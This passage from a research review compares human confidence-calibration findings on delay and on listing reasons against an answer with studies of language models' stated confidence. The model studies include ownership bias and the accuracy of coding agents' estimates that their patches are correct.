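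| Someone else's answer | The question and "1859" together in the user's message, with no sign that the model produced it |

Putting unrelated text between the answer and the judgement would fit the dual-memory account of the human effect, which holds that people judge better once the answer has left short-term memory. Hiding the answer fits that account more directly, since delay hardly helps people who can see the answer. Having the model attempt the question again copies the silent retrieval that people are thought to make after a delay. That retrieval matters both to the dual-memory account and to the view that a good judgement resembles the test. Attributing the answer to someone else matches none of the three explanations, but it fits the more general idea that people infer what they know from cues, because it removes the possibly misleading cue that the answer is one's own.

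The self-fulfilling account does not apply to language models, because answering a question does not change a model's parameters. An attempt can serve as practice for later ones only if it stays in the context.

Hiding the answer also removes all trace of the model's first attempt. Once "1859" is gone, the model's input is the same as if it had never answered, so its delayed rating is a prospective rating. A person who rates her memory after a delay, by contrast, still has whatever she learned.

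### Unrelated text between answer and rating

In people, distraction provides some of the benefit of delay. *Enhanced metamemory at delays* (1997) reports that 2.5 to 30 seconds of distraction immediately after study made judgements of learning more accurate, although delays of four to five minutes improved accuracy more.

A study by Kumaran and colleagues gives reason to doubt that distraction would work on a model. They traced how Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, arrives at its stated confidence. When they copied the model's internal state at the line break just after a low-confidence answer into the same position after a high-confidence answer, the confidence rating fell. The reverse swap raised it. Copying the state from one token later had no such effect. Blocking the position that produces the rating from drawing directly on the question and answer made no more difference than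 a control. In a test with a short prompt, blocking it from drawing on the line break instead changed the first token of the rating in about 21% of cases, compared with about 10% in the control.

The model therefore seems to assess an answer as soon as it has finished writing it, and to retrieve that assessment when asked for a rating. Paragraphs about beekeeping would leave the stored assessment of "1859" unchanged. Kumaran and colleagues regard this as the main way the model produces a rating, but not the only one, and in most of their experiments they did not let the model reason before it rated its answer.

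No work from 2025 or 2026 seems to test delay directly, by putting neutral text of varying length between a factual answer and its rating. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, measured confidence at a second turn. For Llama 3.1 8B on a set of trivia questions, the ECE of stated confidence rose from 0.22 to 0.42. But the message before the second rating was meant to talk the model out of its answer, and often did, so the result concerns persuasion.

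*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) comes closer. Reality monitoring is the ability to distinguish what one perceived from what one imagined. For a model, this means distinguishing what the user wrote from what it wrote itself, which *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* lists under metacognition as "source judgments". Ranjan and colleagues tested six models from the Gemma and Llama families on word pairs. The model copied the second word from the prompt for half of the pairs and made one up for the other half. It then judged where the second word had come from and rated its confidence from 1 to 6.

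In the first experiment, the models made the judgement straight after each pair. They always recognised their own words, and they were more confident when their judgements were right. In the second, they worked through 10 or 20 pairs before judging any, all within one conversation. They recognised their own words only 48% of the time on average, and confidence no longer predicted accuracy. On the six-point scale, confidence was 0.06 points higher for right judgements than for wrong ones without feedback, and 0.06 points lower with feedback after each trial.

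This is the opposite of the human delay effect. The extra text made the task itself harder for the models, and their confidence did not reflect the difficulty. The models had no misleading short-term trace for the delay to remove.

The contrast is weaker than it looks. The models rated each judgement immediately after making it, so the delay came between the event and the question, not between the answer and the rating. Without feedback, most of them could barely tell the two sources apart, so their confidence had little accuracy to reflect. Remembering who wrote a word also differs from knowing a fact, such as when a canal opened. The study does show that adding conversation to imitate a pause can do harm. Even spreading the steps of the first experiment over several turns changed Gemma 3 12B's gamma from 0.77 to −0.28.

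### A fresh conversation with the answer hidden

*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on hiding the answer. In its method, Answer-Free Confidence Estimation, the model sees ten multiple-choice questions in one prompt and estimates how many it can answer correctly. It answers them in a separate prompt. The closest comparison uses a single prompt, in which the model answers the ten questions and then estimates how many it got right. Xu and colleagues also collected ordinary confidence ratings for individual answers. The table gives the mean ECE over nine sets of science questions, from high-school to expert level.

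| Model | Rating each answer | Answering ten, then estimating | Estimating with no answers in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.270 | 0.247 | 0.145 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.332 | 0.387 | 0.138 |
| GPT-4o | 0.232 | 0.179 | 0.132 |

These averages come from the paper's results for each subject. The paper's summary appears to swap the averages for Claude and GPT-4o, so it gives GPT-4o's reduction relative to ordinary ratings as 58%, when the correct figure is 43%.

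Removing the answers reduced overconfidence in all three models, but much of the gain seems to come from lower ratings overall. On college biology, where Llama was right 90% of the time, its ECE rose from 0.014 with ordinary ratings to 0.171 without answers. Llama's and Claude's estimates also changed little with question difficulty, while GPT-4o's followed it more closely. Because each estimate covered ten questions, the experiment does not measure how well a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Hiding the answer could even make this harder, since it removes the assessment that Kumaran and colleagues found just after the answer.

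Still, seeing an answer can mislead a model. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) reports a small test in which Qwen3-8B judged ten candidate answers to each question, one at a time. Its total confidence across the candidates tended to be higher on questions it had answered wrongly. A model that does not know the answer may be more willing to accept whatever answer it sees. If so, seeing "1859" would raise the model's confidence most when it did not know the date.

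Asking a model to judge its answer in a new request does not reliably help if the answer stays visible. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 99 trivia questions. Each model gave a rating along with its answer, then in a second call gave the probability that the fixed answer was true. The second call lowered AUROC from 0.956 to 0.920 for DeepSeek and raised it from 0.937 to 0.959 for Claude, but the models made only nine and eight errors, too few for either change to be informative. Two equivalent rewordings of the second request reduced Claude's AUROC to 0.927 and 0.909, both larger changes than the difference between the two procedures.

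A fresh conversation may be more useful for reviewing longer work. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) found that a model reviewed its output better in a new session than by reviewing it twice in the original session. The second review in the original session showed no reliable gain over a single one. The two conditions also differed in the language of the review, and the study measured the quality of the reviews, not confidence. The work under review stayed visible in the new session, so the benefit, if real, comes from removing the conversation that led to the work.

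### A new attempt before rating

Researchers usually study new attempts by measuring how much several separate answers agree. The model does not see the new attempts, and a formula replaces its judgement.

Meyer and colleagues sampled three new answers to each question and used the share that matched the original answer as a confidence score. This score separated right answers from wrong ones less well than any of their other signals, with an AUROC of 0.765 for DeepSeek and 0.790 for Claude. All three new answers repeated the original mistake in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Claude's eight. If a model has learned the wrong opening date for the canal, 1859, it will probably give that date every time, and the wrong answer will get the highest possible confidence score.

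The poor result comes partly from the scoring. Three attempts allow only four possible scores, so many right and wrong answers tie, which pulls AUROC towards 0.5. Averaging agreement with stated confidence raised AUROC slightly for DeepSeek and lowered it slightly for Claude, but neither change was statistically reliable. Xu and colleagues averaged stated confidence over three sampled answers. The mean ECE was 0.344 for Llama, 0.404 for Claude and 0.290 for GPT-4o, all worse than with a single ordinary rating.

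The study of five small Qwen models described earlier found the reverse. Agreement among ten answers separated right answers from wrong ones much better than stated confidence did. The two results may be compatible, because the Qwen models got most of their questions wrong, whereas DeepSeek and Claude got more than 90% right. A model that is guessing will often give a different answer the next time, which lowers agreement. When a model gets most questions right, a larger share of its errors may be wrong answers that it gives consistently, which agreement cannot detect.

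This problem hardly arose in the human experiments. The right answer was the word the participant had just studied, and the main danger was forgetting it, which retrieval tests well. A model does not forget between attempts, so trying again mainly shows how stable its answer is. Nobody seems to have tested the version in the Suez example, in which the model sees the old and new answers together and then gives a rating. That test would be most informative when the answers differ, since 1859 and 1869 cannot both be right.

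### The answer presented as someone else's

Chat models receive a conversation in a fixed format that marks which text came from the user and which came from the model, called the assistant. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) used this format to test whether models are more confident in an answer when it appears to be their own, a tendency the paper calls ownership bias. In the ordinary prompt, the user asks a multiple-choice question, the answer appears in the assistant's turn, and the user then asks how confident the model is in "your answer". In the reframed prompt, one user message contains both the question and the answer and asks about "the answer".

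They tested six open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and measured the models' confidence in three ways. The table shows the average increase in confidence and ECE when the answer was in the assistant's turn.

| How the model gave its confidence | Increase in confidence | Increase in ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of replying that the answer is true | 0.158 | 0.098 |
| Stated percentage | 0.181 | 0.179 |
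| Verbal label, from "very low" to "very high" | 0.268 | 0.261 |

The paper's headline figure of up to 26% refers to the averages for verbal labels, but individual models varied widely. When models stated their confidence as a percentage, it rose by 35 points for Qwen3 30B but by less than two for Llama 3.1 70B. GPT-5.2 also showed the bias, with increases of 8 to 22 points depending on the method. The direction of the bias is surprising because models are known for agreeing with users, which should have made them more confident in the user's answer.

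The effect on calibration is harder to interpret. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues put each of the four options into the prompt in turn, so three quarters of the answers were wrong, and the model would not have chosen many of its "own" answers. On such a set, anything that lowers an overconfident model's ratings improves its calibration. For percentages and labels, ECE fell by almost exactly as much as confidence did, and subtracting a constant from every rating could have the same effect.

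Two further results suggest that the bias is not just a product of this design. First, the gap also appeared on mathematics problems and on questions without listed options. Second, models' confidence ratings for four mutually exclusive options should add up to 100%, but the totals were higher on average. Depending on the method, the average total was between 198% and 315% when the answers were in the assistant's turn and between 135% and 243% when they were in the user's. Moving the answers to the user's turn made the ratings more coherent, but they were still too high.

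Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues do not report AUROC, so it is unclear whether reframing improves how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Their scatter plots show a group of wrong answers that received almost no confidence when presented as the user's, but as much as 60% when presented as the assistant's. If right answers lose less confidence than these wrong ones, reframing does more than subtract a constant. The two prompts also differ in wording and number of messages, so ownership may not explain the whole gap. A cleaner test would keep the wording and number of turns the same, use only answers the model had actually given, and compare the result with ordinary recalibration.

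## How listing reasons against an answer changes people's confidence

Looking for reasons why they may be wrong is meant to make people use information they already have but would otherwise neglect, whereas delay helps by changing the information they have when they judge themselves. The main evidence comes from general-knowledge quizzes in which people choose an answer and then rate their confidence in it. People are often overconfident. *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) cites studies in which people were right about 75% of the time when they were 90% sure, and about 80% of the time when they were certain. Koriat and colleagues suspected that people think mainly of evidence for the answer they prefer, and ran two experiments to test this.

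### The 1980 experiments

In the first experiment, 73 volunteers answered two sets of ten questions, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. For the first set, they chose an answer and gave the probability, from 0.5 to 1, that it was right. For the second set, they first had to list every reason they could find for and against each answer, including vague memories and gut feelings. They rated the strength of each reason from 1 to 7, and only then chose an answer and gave a probability. This took about three minutes per question. The table shows the results for the 68 people who completed the task properly.

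| Measure | Ordinary ratings | After listing reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers right | 0.629 | 0.669 |
| Mean confidence | 0.720 | 0.697 |
| Overconfidence | 0.091 | 0.028 |
| Calibration error | 0.022 | 0.005 |
| Resolution | 0.009 | 0.018 |
| Brier score | 0.246 | 0.209 |

Calibration error here is the first term of the Brier score. Its square root, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy, fell from about 15 percentage points to 7. Koriat and colleagues call this some of the best calibration they had observed. The improvement was about as large as in an earlier study that trained people over 11 sessions of 200 questions, with feedback after each session.

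Overconfidence fell by 6.3 points, of which 4.0 came from a higher share of right answers and 2.3 from lower confidence ratings. Listing reasons before choosing evidently gave people a chance to choose better, although the rise in accuracy was not statistically reliable. Resolution, the measure of discrimination, doubled, but this change was not reliable either. The experiment therefore provides good evidence that calibration improved, but only weak evidence that discrimination did.

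It also leaves open which part of the exercise helped. Everyone listed reasons in the second half, so practice or the extra effort could have contributed. For the second experiment, Koriat and colleagues recruited 200 more volunteers, who answered 30 questions in the ordinary way and then 30 more with a writing task. This time they chose an answer, wrote, and then gave a probability. One group wrote the best reason supporting their choice, another wrote the best reason contradicting it, and the rest wrote one of each. A contradicting reason could be evidence against the chosen answer or evidence for the rejected one.

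| What people wrote | Overconfidence, ordinary | Overconfidence, with writing | Calibration error, ordinary | Calibration error, with writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A supporting reason | 0.098 | 0.094 | 0.020 | 0.018 |
| A contradicting reason | 0.074 | 0.052 | 0.015 | 0.009 |
| One of each | 0.067 | 0.057 | 0.012 | 0.006 |

Only the group that wrote a contradicting reason showed a statistically reliable improvement in calibration. Writing a supporting reason made no difference, presumably because people think of supporting reasons anyway. This suggests the improvement didn't come from extra effort, since writing a supporting reason also takes work. It probably didn't come from practice either, because calibration did not improve steadily over either half of the quiz.

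The improvement was much smaller than in the first experiment. The typical gap between confidence and accuracy fell from about 12 points to 9.5, and the drop in overconfidence was not reliable by itself. The experiment shows better calibration, but Koriat and colleagues do not report resolution for it, so it is unclear whether discrimination also improved.

### Why one reason of each kind did not help

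Koriat and colleagues expected that writing one reason of each kind would help, because the supporting reason should have no effect and the contradicting reason should help as much as it does alone. When they read the responses, they found that the contradicting reasons in this group were seldom independent of the supporting ones, and were often just qualifications of them or doubts about them. For example, someone might choose Rome because she remembers a painting of the Sabines, then add that she may be misremembering the painting. She would have written a contradicting reason without considering whether anything connects the Sabines with India.

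One possible explanation is that even a single supporting reason sets the direction of a person's thinking, unless she has to look for every contradicting reason, as people did in the first experiment. Koriat and colleagues admit that they do not fully understand the result.

Writing a contradicting reason and writing one reason of each kind may differ less in their effects than the usual summary suggests. Calibration error fell by 0.006 in both groups, and the group that wrote one of each ended with the lower error. Only one of the falls was statistically reliable, but that does not show that the two instructions had different effects. Better evidence against the balanced instruction comes from a follow-up in which 44 people wrote one reason in favour of each answer before choosing, and their calibration did not improve.

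### A biased search, or a hint?

In Koriat and colleagues' account, people search their memory until they choose an answer, then review the evidence to decide how confident to be. The researchers found signs of bias at both stages. In the first experiment, people listed an average of 18.3 reasons in favour of an answer and 13.4 reasons against one, even though the instructions asked for both. Their confidence depended almost entirely on the reasons that supported their choice.

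| Type of reason | Correlation between its strength and confidence |
|---|---|
| For the chosen answer | 0.66 |
| Against the rejected answer | 0.39 |
| For the rejected answer | 0.00 |
| Against the chosen answer | −0.02 |

If people ignored the contradicting reasons even after writing them down, as these correlations imply, it is hard to see how writing them could have helped. Koriat and colleagues suggest that having to write such reasons makes people less confident in general, but that they still use the supporting evidence to decide which answers to trust more. On this explanation, the exercise lowers every rating by about the same amount and does not improve discrimination between right and wrong answers.

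The wording of the request might also cause a general drop in confidence. Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein (1983), in *Categorical Confidence*, point out that people do not ordinarily list reasons against their own answers, so some may take the instruction as a hint to be less confident. If so, the exercise could make self-assessment less accurate on an easy quiz, where people already tend to be underconfident.

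*The Psychology of Confidence*, a report from Perceptronics, the company where Lichtenstein and Fischhoff did this research, gives reasons to doubt that a hint is the whole explanation. Plain warnings about overconfidence have little effect on people, so a subtle hint should have less. The report also describes an experiment by Beyth-Marom and Lichtenstein that avoids the hint. They gave some people questions with one possible answer and others the same questions with a second possible answer added, which should prompt people to think of contrary evidence without suggesting that they doubt themselves. Adding the second answer reduced overconfidence and improved calibration, which supports the idea that people neglect alternatives. But when they asked another group for reasons for and against their answers, performance did not improve, so the experiment failed to reproduce the benefit of listing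 reasons.

### Being fair, considering the opposite and considering an alternative

Advice to keep an open mind can mean several things. Someone who is sure that a team will win its league could try to judge the team's chances fairly, but that gives her a goal without a method. She could instead consider the opposite, by looking for reasons the team will not win, or consider an alternative, by working out how a particular rival might win.

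Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, compared telling people to consider the opposite with telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible. One experiment tested how people assess new evidence on social issues, which they tend to accept if it agrees with what they already believe. The other looked at how people test their impressions of someone's personality. In both, considering the opposite corrected the bias more. It is less plausible that people were simply responding to a hint about what the experimenter wanted, since the instruction to be unbiased makes that at least as clear. The bias was also corrected without an explicit instruction when the materials made the opposite possibility more obvious.

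Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found a similar benefit in a study of anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to shift towards a number they have just seen. Experts who listed arguments against the number were less influenced by it.

In a study published in 1995, the psychologists Edward Hirt and Keith Markman asked people to explain how an event might turn out and then judge how likely the various outcomes were. Explaining a single outcome makes it seem more likely. Also explaining a second outcome reduced this bias if the second was plausible, even when it was not the opposite of the first. Thinking of one alternative seems to lead people to think of others.

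These experiments measured bias in people's opinions, estimates and forecasts, not calibration or discrimination. That bias may have the same cause as overconfidence, but it is not the same thing. The experiments also don't show which instruction is best for a quiz. When a question has two options, considering the opposite and considering an alternative are equivalent. If the options are Roman and Indian, for example, a reason to think that the Sabines were not Roman is also a reason to think that they were Indian. With four options, a person can doubt her answer without favouring any other, or argue for one alternative and still ignore the remaining two.

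### Failed replications

The benefit of listing reasons is much less well established than that of delay. Nobody seems to have combined the calibration experiments in a meta-analysis, and several attempts to reproduce the effect have failed. *Option fixation* (Sieck, Merkle and Van Zandt, 2007) cites two of these failures, from 1982 and 1992.

Allwood and Granhag (1996), in *The Effects of Arguments on Realism in Confidence Judgments*, tested whether it matters who supplies the argument. In their first experiment, people received prepared arguments for or against the answer they had chosen, sometimes with a second argument against the first. Calibration and overconfidence both tended to increase, but the only reliable change was an increase in overconfidence in one of the four conditions. In their second experiment, people read a prepared argument against their answer, wrote their own, or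 did neither. Their confidence was equally realistic in all three cases, although they thought the prepared arguments were stronger than their own. Weak counter-arguments are therefore probably not the only reason the exercise fails.

In the largest test outside the laboratory, Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (*Insightful or Wishful*, 2010) asked 481 American litigators to choose a case they expected to go to trial within 6 to 12 months, state the minimum outcome that would count as a win, and give the probability of achieving it. Before giving the probability, 212 of them had to think of reasons why they might fail. The lawyers predicted that they would achieve their goals in 64% of cases and did so in about 57%.

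Mean confidence was 64.3% in both groups. Lawyers who gave estimates above 60% were clearly overconfident whether or not they had listed reasons. The groups differed only among lawyers who gave estimates below 45%, where those who had listed no reasons were underconfident and those who had listed some were well calibrated. But this comparison involves only 65 lawyers, and the exercise was meant to correct overconfidence, not underconfidence. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues measured calibration, but did not test whether listing reasons helped lawyers tell the cases they would win from those they would lose.

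This result is only limited evidence against the 1980 experiments. Judging by the spread of the lawyers' estimates, the study could have missed a change in mean confidence of up to about 3.6 points, which is more than the 2.3-point change in the first 1980 experiment. People taking the quiz could also choose a better answer after listing their reasons, and more right answers accounted for most of the drop in overconfidence. The lawyers had already set their goals, so only their confidence ratings could improve. Still, the study shows that listing reasons did not produce the large drop in confidence needed to correct the lawyers' forecasts.

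Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues suggest that the lawyers had too much at stake. In earlier experiments, thinking about the weaknesses of one's case reduced bias, but those participants were arguing simulated cases that the experimenters had assigned. A lawyer is committed to a real client and can influence the outcome, so she may overestimate how much depends on her. Most of the reasons the lawyers gave concerned the facts of the case, the judge or jury, or the witnesses, and only 3% concerned their own skill, preparation or experience. Eighteen lawyers could not or would not give any reason.

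### When counter-reasons are hard to find

People find it difficult to think of reasons against their own answers. In the second 1980 experiment, 11 of the 66 people who had to write a contradicting reason wrote only or mostly supporting ones. Koriat and colleagues left these 11 people out of the main analysis, but the improvement was still reliable with them included.

Asking people to list many reasons against an answer can backfire because the task is difficult. In 2002 the psychologists Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker studied hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an event that one could have predicted it. They asked people to list either two or ten ways the event could have turned out differently. Those who had to list ten showed more hindsight bias, apparently because they took the difficulty of the task as a sign that there were few plausible alternatives.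 A person who struggles to find a fifth reason against her answer may similarly conclude that the answer is right.

Sanna and colleagues measured hindsight bias, not calibration, so their result only suggests a risk for confidence ratings. It is compatible with the first 1980 experiment, which asked people for every reason they could find, because those people could stop when they ran out of ideas and listed only about three reasons per question. Asking for a fixed, large number of reasons is riskier than asking for whatever comes to mind.

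Sieck and colleagues offer a broader explanation of why listing reasons often fails. They argue that people settle almost immediately on the more familiar option, search memory for an explanation of why it is true, and hardly consider the other option. Asking people for reasons against the option they chose keeps their attention on that option. Listing reasons is also an awkward way to search memory, because people do not store what they know as lists of reasons for and against. Sieck and colleagues therefore asked people to make a case for each option separately.

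In one experiment, 141 students took a personal finance quiz with two options per question. Some chose an answer and rated their confidence in the usual way. Others chose an answer, then saw each option alone, wrote an explanation of why it was true, and estimated the probability that it was true. The two probabilities did not have to add up to 100%, so the researchers divided the rating of the chosen option by the total. For example, ratings of 80% for the chosen option and 40% for the other give a confidence of 80/120, or 67%.

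Explaining both options reduced confidence and overconfidence, and on some questions it made people underconfident. Part of the reduction is arithmetic, since dividing by the total lowers confidence whenever the two ratings add up to more than 100%. But the procedure also seems to have made confidence more responsive to the question. In an earlier experiment with 184 students, who rated the options separately but did not write explanations, a plausible wrong option lowered confidence more than it did with ordinary ratings. Subtracting a constant from every rating could not produce this difference. The later experiment showed a similar but unreliable pattern. Sieck and colleagues did not measure discrimination, so it is unclear how much the extra responsiveness helps people tell their right answers from their wrong ones.

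### Neglected evidence or neglected ignorance

The explanations so far assume that people overlook something they know. Walters, Fernbach and colleagues propose in *Known Unknowns* that people also fail to notice what they do not know. Suppose someone is asked which of four cars has the largest engine and chooses the Nissan Altima. She may have no evidence for the other three, so she finds none when she looks for it. But she may also not know whether the Mitsubishi Lancer is a saloon or an SUV, and noticing this gap should make her less sure. The missing information could favour her answer or another, so she has a reason to move her confidence towards that of a guess, which is 25% with four options and 50% with two.

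In the first of three studies, 134 students answered ten two-option questions, listed the thoughts behind their confidence on three of them, and rated how far each thought concerned something unknown. Those who thought more about unknowns were less confident and less overconfident. How strongly their thoughts favoured the chosen answer did not predict their overconfidence. The study was correlational, as Walters and colleagues acknowledge, so people may have mentioned unknowns because they already felt unsure.

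In this study, people were less confident but more often right on questions where they thought more about unknowns. This reduces average overconfidence, but good discrimination would mean being more confident on the questions they were more likely to get right. Walters and colleagues had not predicted the pattern, and with three questions per person it may not mean much. Still, it complicates the case for the remedy, because it shows that average overconfidence can fall without people getting better at telling which of their answers are right.

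The other two studies compared remedies. In one, 254 students answered eight questions with four options each. Some received no special instruction, others wrote two reasons supporting an option they had rejected, and the rest listed two pieces of missing information that would help them decide.

| Instruction | Mean confidence | Share right | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.1% | 37.6% | 23.5 points |
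| Consider the alternative | 61.4% | 44.2% | 17.2 points |
| Consider the unknowns | 56.8% | 41.3% | 15.5 points |

The two remedies reduced overconfidence by about the same amount. Considering the unknowns made people less confident, while considering the alternative helped them answer more questions correctly without lowering their confidence, presumably because some of them realised that a rejected option was better and switched to it. Walters and colleagues note that accuracy also rose in the 1980 experiment, but they give the later accuracy as 69.7%, which was the mean confidence. The correct figure is 66.9%.

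The last study used two-option questions drawn at random from a large pool covering nine subjects. Each of 250 adults answered ten questions without special instructions, then ten more using one of the two remedies. Considering the unknowns reduced overconfidence from 5.5 points to 0.8. Considering the alternative reduced it from 4.5 points to 3.4, which was not a reliable change, and this time it did not improve accuracy. Considering the unknowns lowered confidence more, but the two reductions in overconfidence did not differ reliably, so it has not been shown to correct overconfidence better.

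Walters and colleagues found that asking people to consider what they did not know reduced overconfidence from 15.3 points to 6.8 in subjects where people were usually overconfident, and had little effect in subjects where they were well calibrated or underconfident. Asking about unknowns may seem an even plainer hint to lower ratings than asking for counter-reasons, but a hint alone should have lowered confidence on every subject. This result is therefore the best evidence that the remedy does more than lower confidence by a constant amount. However, the difference between the two kinds of subject fell just short of statistical significance, and the researchers did not measure how well confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones within a subject.

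Asking people to list what they don't know should help least when they know too little about a subject to see what they are missing. Walters and colleagues give the example of an analyst judging whether a country has nuclear weapons. If she knows that such weapons need enriched uranium, a prompt can remind her that she does not know whether the country has any. An analyst who has never heard of enrichment cannot list it as a gap.

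## Asking a language model for evidence against its own answer

A user can ask a model to find faults in its answer before rating it, or to consider alternatives by listing several possible answers with the probability of each. Fault-finding has been tested most fully in programming, where software tests determine whether an answer is right.

### Coding agents that look for bugs

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied coding agents, which are language models that read files, edit code and run commands over many steps. Three models each attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software problems whose solutions change an average of 107 lines across about four files. GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 27% and Gemini 3 Pro solved 22%.

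For every task, a second agent running the same model as the coding agent estimated the chance of success. It could read the code but could not run or change it. Before the work began, it saw only the task and the existing code. During the work, it judged the coding agent's progress after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. After the work, it reviewed the finished patch (the set of changes to the code) and estimated the chance that the patch was correct. To elicit opposing evidence, the prompt for another version of this review instructed the agent to find problems, such as edge cases and gaps, and report them before giving an estimate.

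| Model | Tasks solved | Mean estimate before the work | Mean estimate, ordinary review | Mean estimate, bug-finding review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Looking for bugs lowered the average estimate by 12 to 15 points compared with an ordinary review. Claude's average, the best of the three, was still 20 points too high. The next table shows how accurate the estimates were, with 95% intervals for AUROC where the paper gives them.

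| Model | Measure | Before the work | Ordinary review | Bug-finding review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | ECE | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| | AUROC | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | ECE | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| | AUROC | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | ECE | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| | AUROC | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

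Bug-finding clearly improved calibration, but the evidence on discrimination is weak. Only the interval for Claude's bug-finding review lies entirely above 0.5, and it barely does. In all three models, the estimate made before the work separated successes from failures slightly better than the ordinary review did, although the reviewer had seen the patch. The intervals overlap so much that this could be chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. In one task, involving a web browser's dark-mode setting, the early estimate was 45% because the agent could not look up the setting's exact name. With a reasonable-looking name in the patch, the estimate rose to 82%, but the patch failed.

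A bug-finding review took an average of 23.4 steps and $0.52, compared with 12.7 steps and $0.23 for an ordinary review. Some of the improvement may therefore come from reading more code rather than from being asked to find bugs. The 1980 experiments on people addressed this problem by having one group write supporting reasons, which took similar effort. The study did not include the equivalent control, an ordinary review of the same length as the bug-finding one.

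Anyone who used these estimates to accept patches automatically would still accept many bad ones. The share of failed tasks with an estimate of 70% or more fell from 72% with ordinary review to 45% with bug-finding. The bug-finding reviews also had poor Brier scores of 0.31 for GPT, 0.51 for Gemini and 0.26 for Claude. Giving every task the model's actual success rate would have scored better, at 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20.

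### A lower rating or a better one

The drop in ECE does not show whether the search for bugs provided any information. In all three models, ECE fell by almost exactly as much as the average estimate did, as it would if someone subtracted a constant from every estimate.

Kaddour and colleagues compared how far the bug-finding prompt lowered the reviewer's estimates on tasks that succeeded and tasks that failed. The estimates should fall further on the failures if the reviewer is finding real faults, and equally on both if the prompt only makes it more pessimistic.

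| Model | Fall in estimate, successes | Fall in estimate, failures | p-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.09 |

For GPT, the search made the reviewer more pessimistic about everything. The researchers also recalibrated GPT's ordinary reviews with Platt scaling, which passes each estimate through a fitted S-shaped curve:

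recalibrated estimate = σ(a × estimate + b)

Here σ is the S-shaped curve, and a and b come from past results. Platt scaling reduced ECE to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for bug-finding. The 0.01 is probably too low. With 100 tasks, the success rate itself has a sampling error of about five points, so an ECE of one point suggests that the researchers tested the curve on the same tasks they fitted it to. The error would be larger on new tasks, but it would have to be many times larger to exceed bug-finding's. Recalibration also did not make the estimates more informative. Because the AUROC is only 0.58, recalibration mostly moves every estimate close to 35%.

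The results for Gemini and Claude are what we would expect if the models were finding real faults, and their AUROC rose by 0.06 and 0.09 respectively. Neither increase is statistically significant, and Gemini solved only 22 tasks, so a handful of cases could account for its result. The study is some evidence that looking for bugs helps some models tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, but a larger sample could easily overturn this finding.

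Before starting work, the three models agreed on whether a task would succeed in 87% of cases, counting any estimate above 50% as a prediction of success, and 13% of these shared predictions were right. When asked to find bugs, they agreed in 44% of cases, and 38% of the shared predictions were right. Kaddour and colleagues describe this as productive disagreement. The result is less impressive than it looks, because most tasks failed, so lowering every estimate would also have turned some wrong predictions of success into right predictions of failure. Predicting failure every time would have been right for 65% to 78% of tasks, depending on the model.

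### What a useful objection looks like

A patch for OpenLibrary, an online library catalogue, shows how bug-finding can work. The patch was meant to make the catalogue's search return identifiers from Project Runeberg, a digital archive. It added one line, putting the new field on the list of fields the software requests from its search engine. The ordinary reviewer noted that the line matched those for similar identifiers and gave the patch an 85% chance of being correct.

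The bug-finding reviewer followed the data one step further. After the search engine replies, a separate function assembles the result for the user. That function did not include the new field, so the user would never see the identifier even if the search engine returned it. This reviewer gave the patch a 25% chance of succeeding, and the patch failed. The estimate contributed 0.06 to the Brier score, compared with 0.72 for the ordinary review.

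This objection was useful because it did not depend on the argument in favour of the patch. The added line did match the others, but that was irrelevant to whether the rest of the software would pass the field on. The objection was also easy to check by reading the function.

In another task, which involved an authentication error, the bug-finding reviewer mentioned only minor concerns, said they did not affect the patch's main use, and gave the patch 85%, but it also failed. Like many people who wrote one reason of each kind in the 1980 experiments, the reviewer had qualified its view without looking for a separate reason to reject it.

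### Estimates during the work, and combined estimates

The estimates made during the work show that a fall in confidence may mean little. The table gives the average estimate at each point, followed by AUROC.

| Model | After 25% of steps | After 50% | After 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67%, 0.53 | 63%, 0.51 | 47%, 0.53 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87%, 0.49 | 80%, 0.64 | 67%, 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58%, 0.62 | 37%, 0.52 | 17%, 0.52 |

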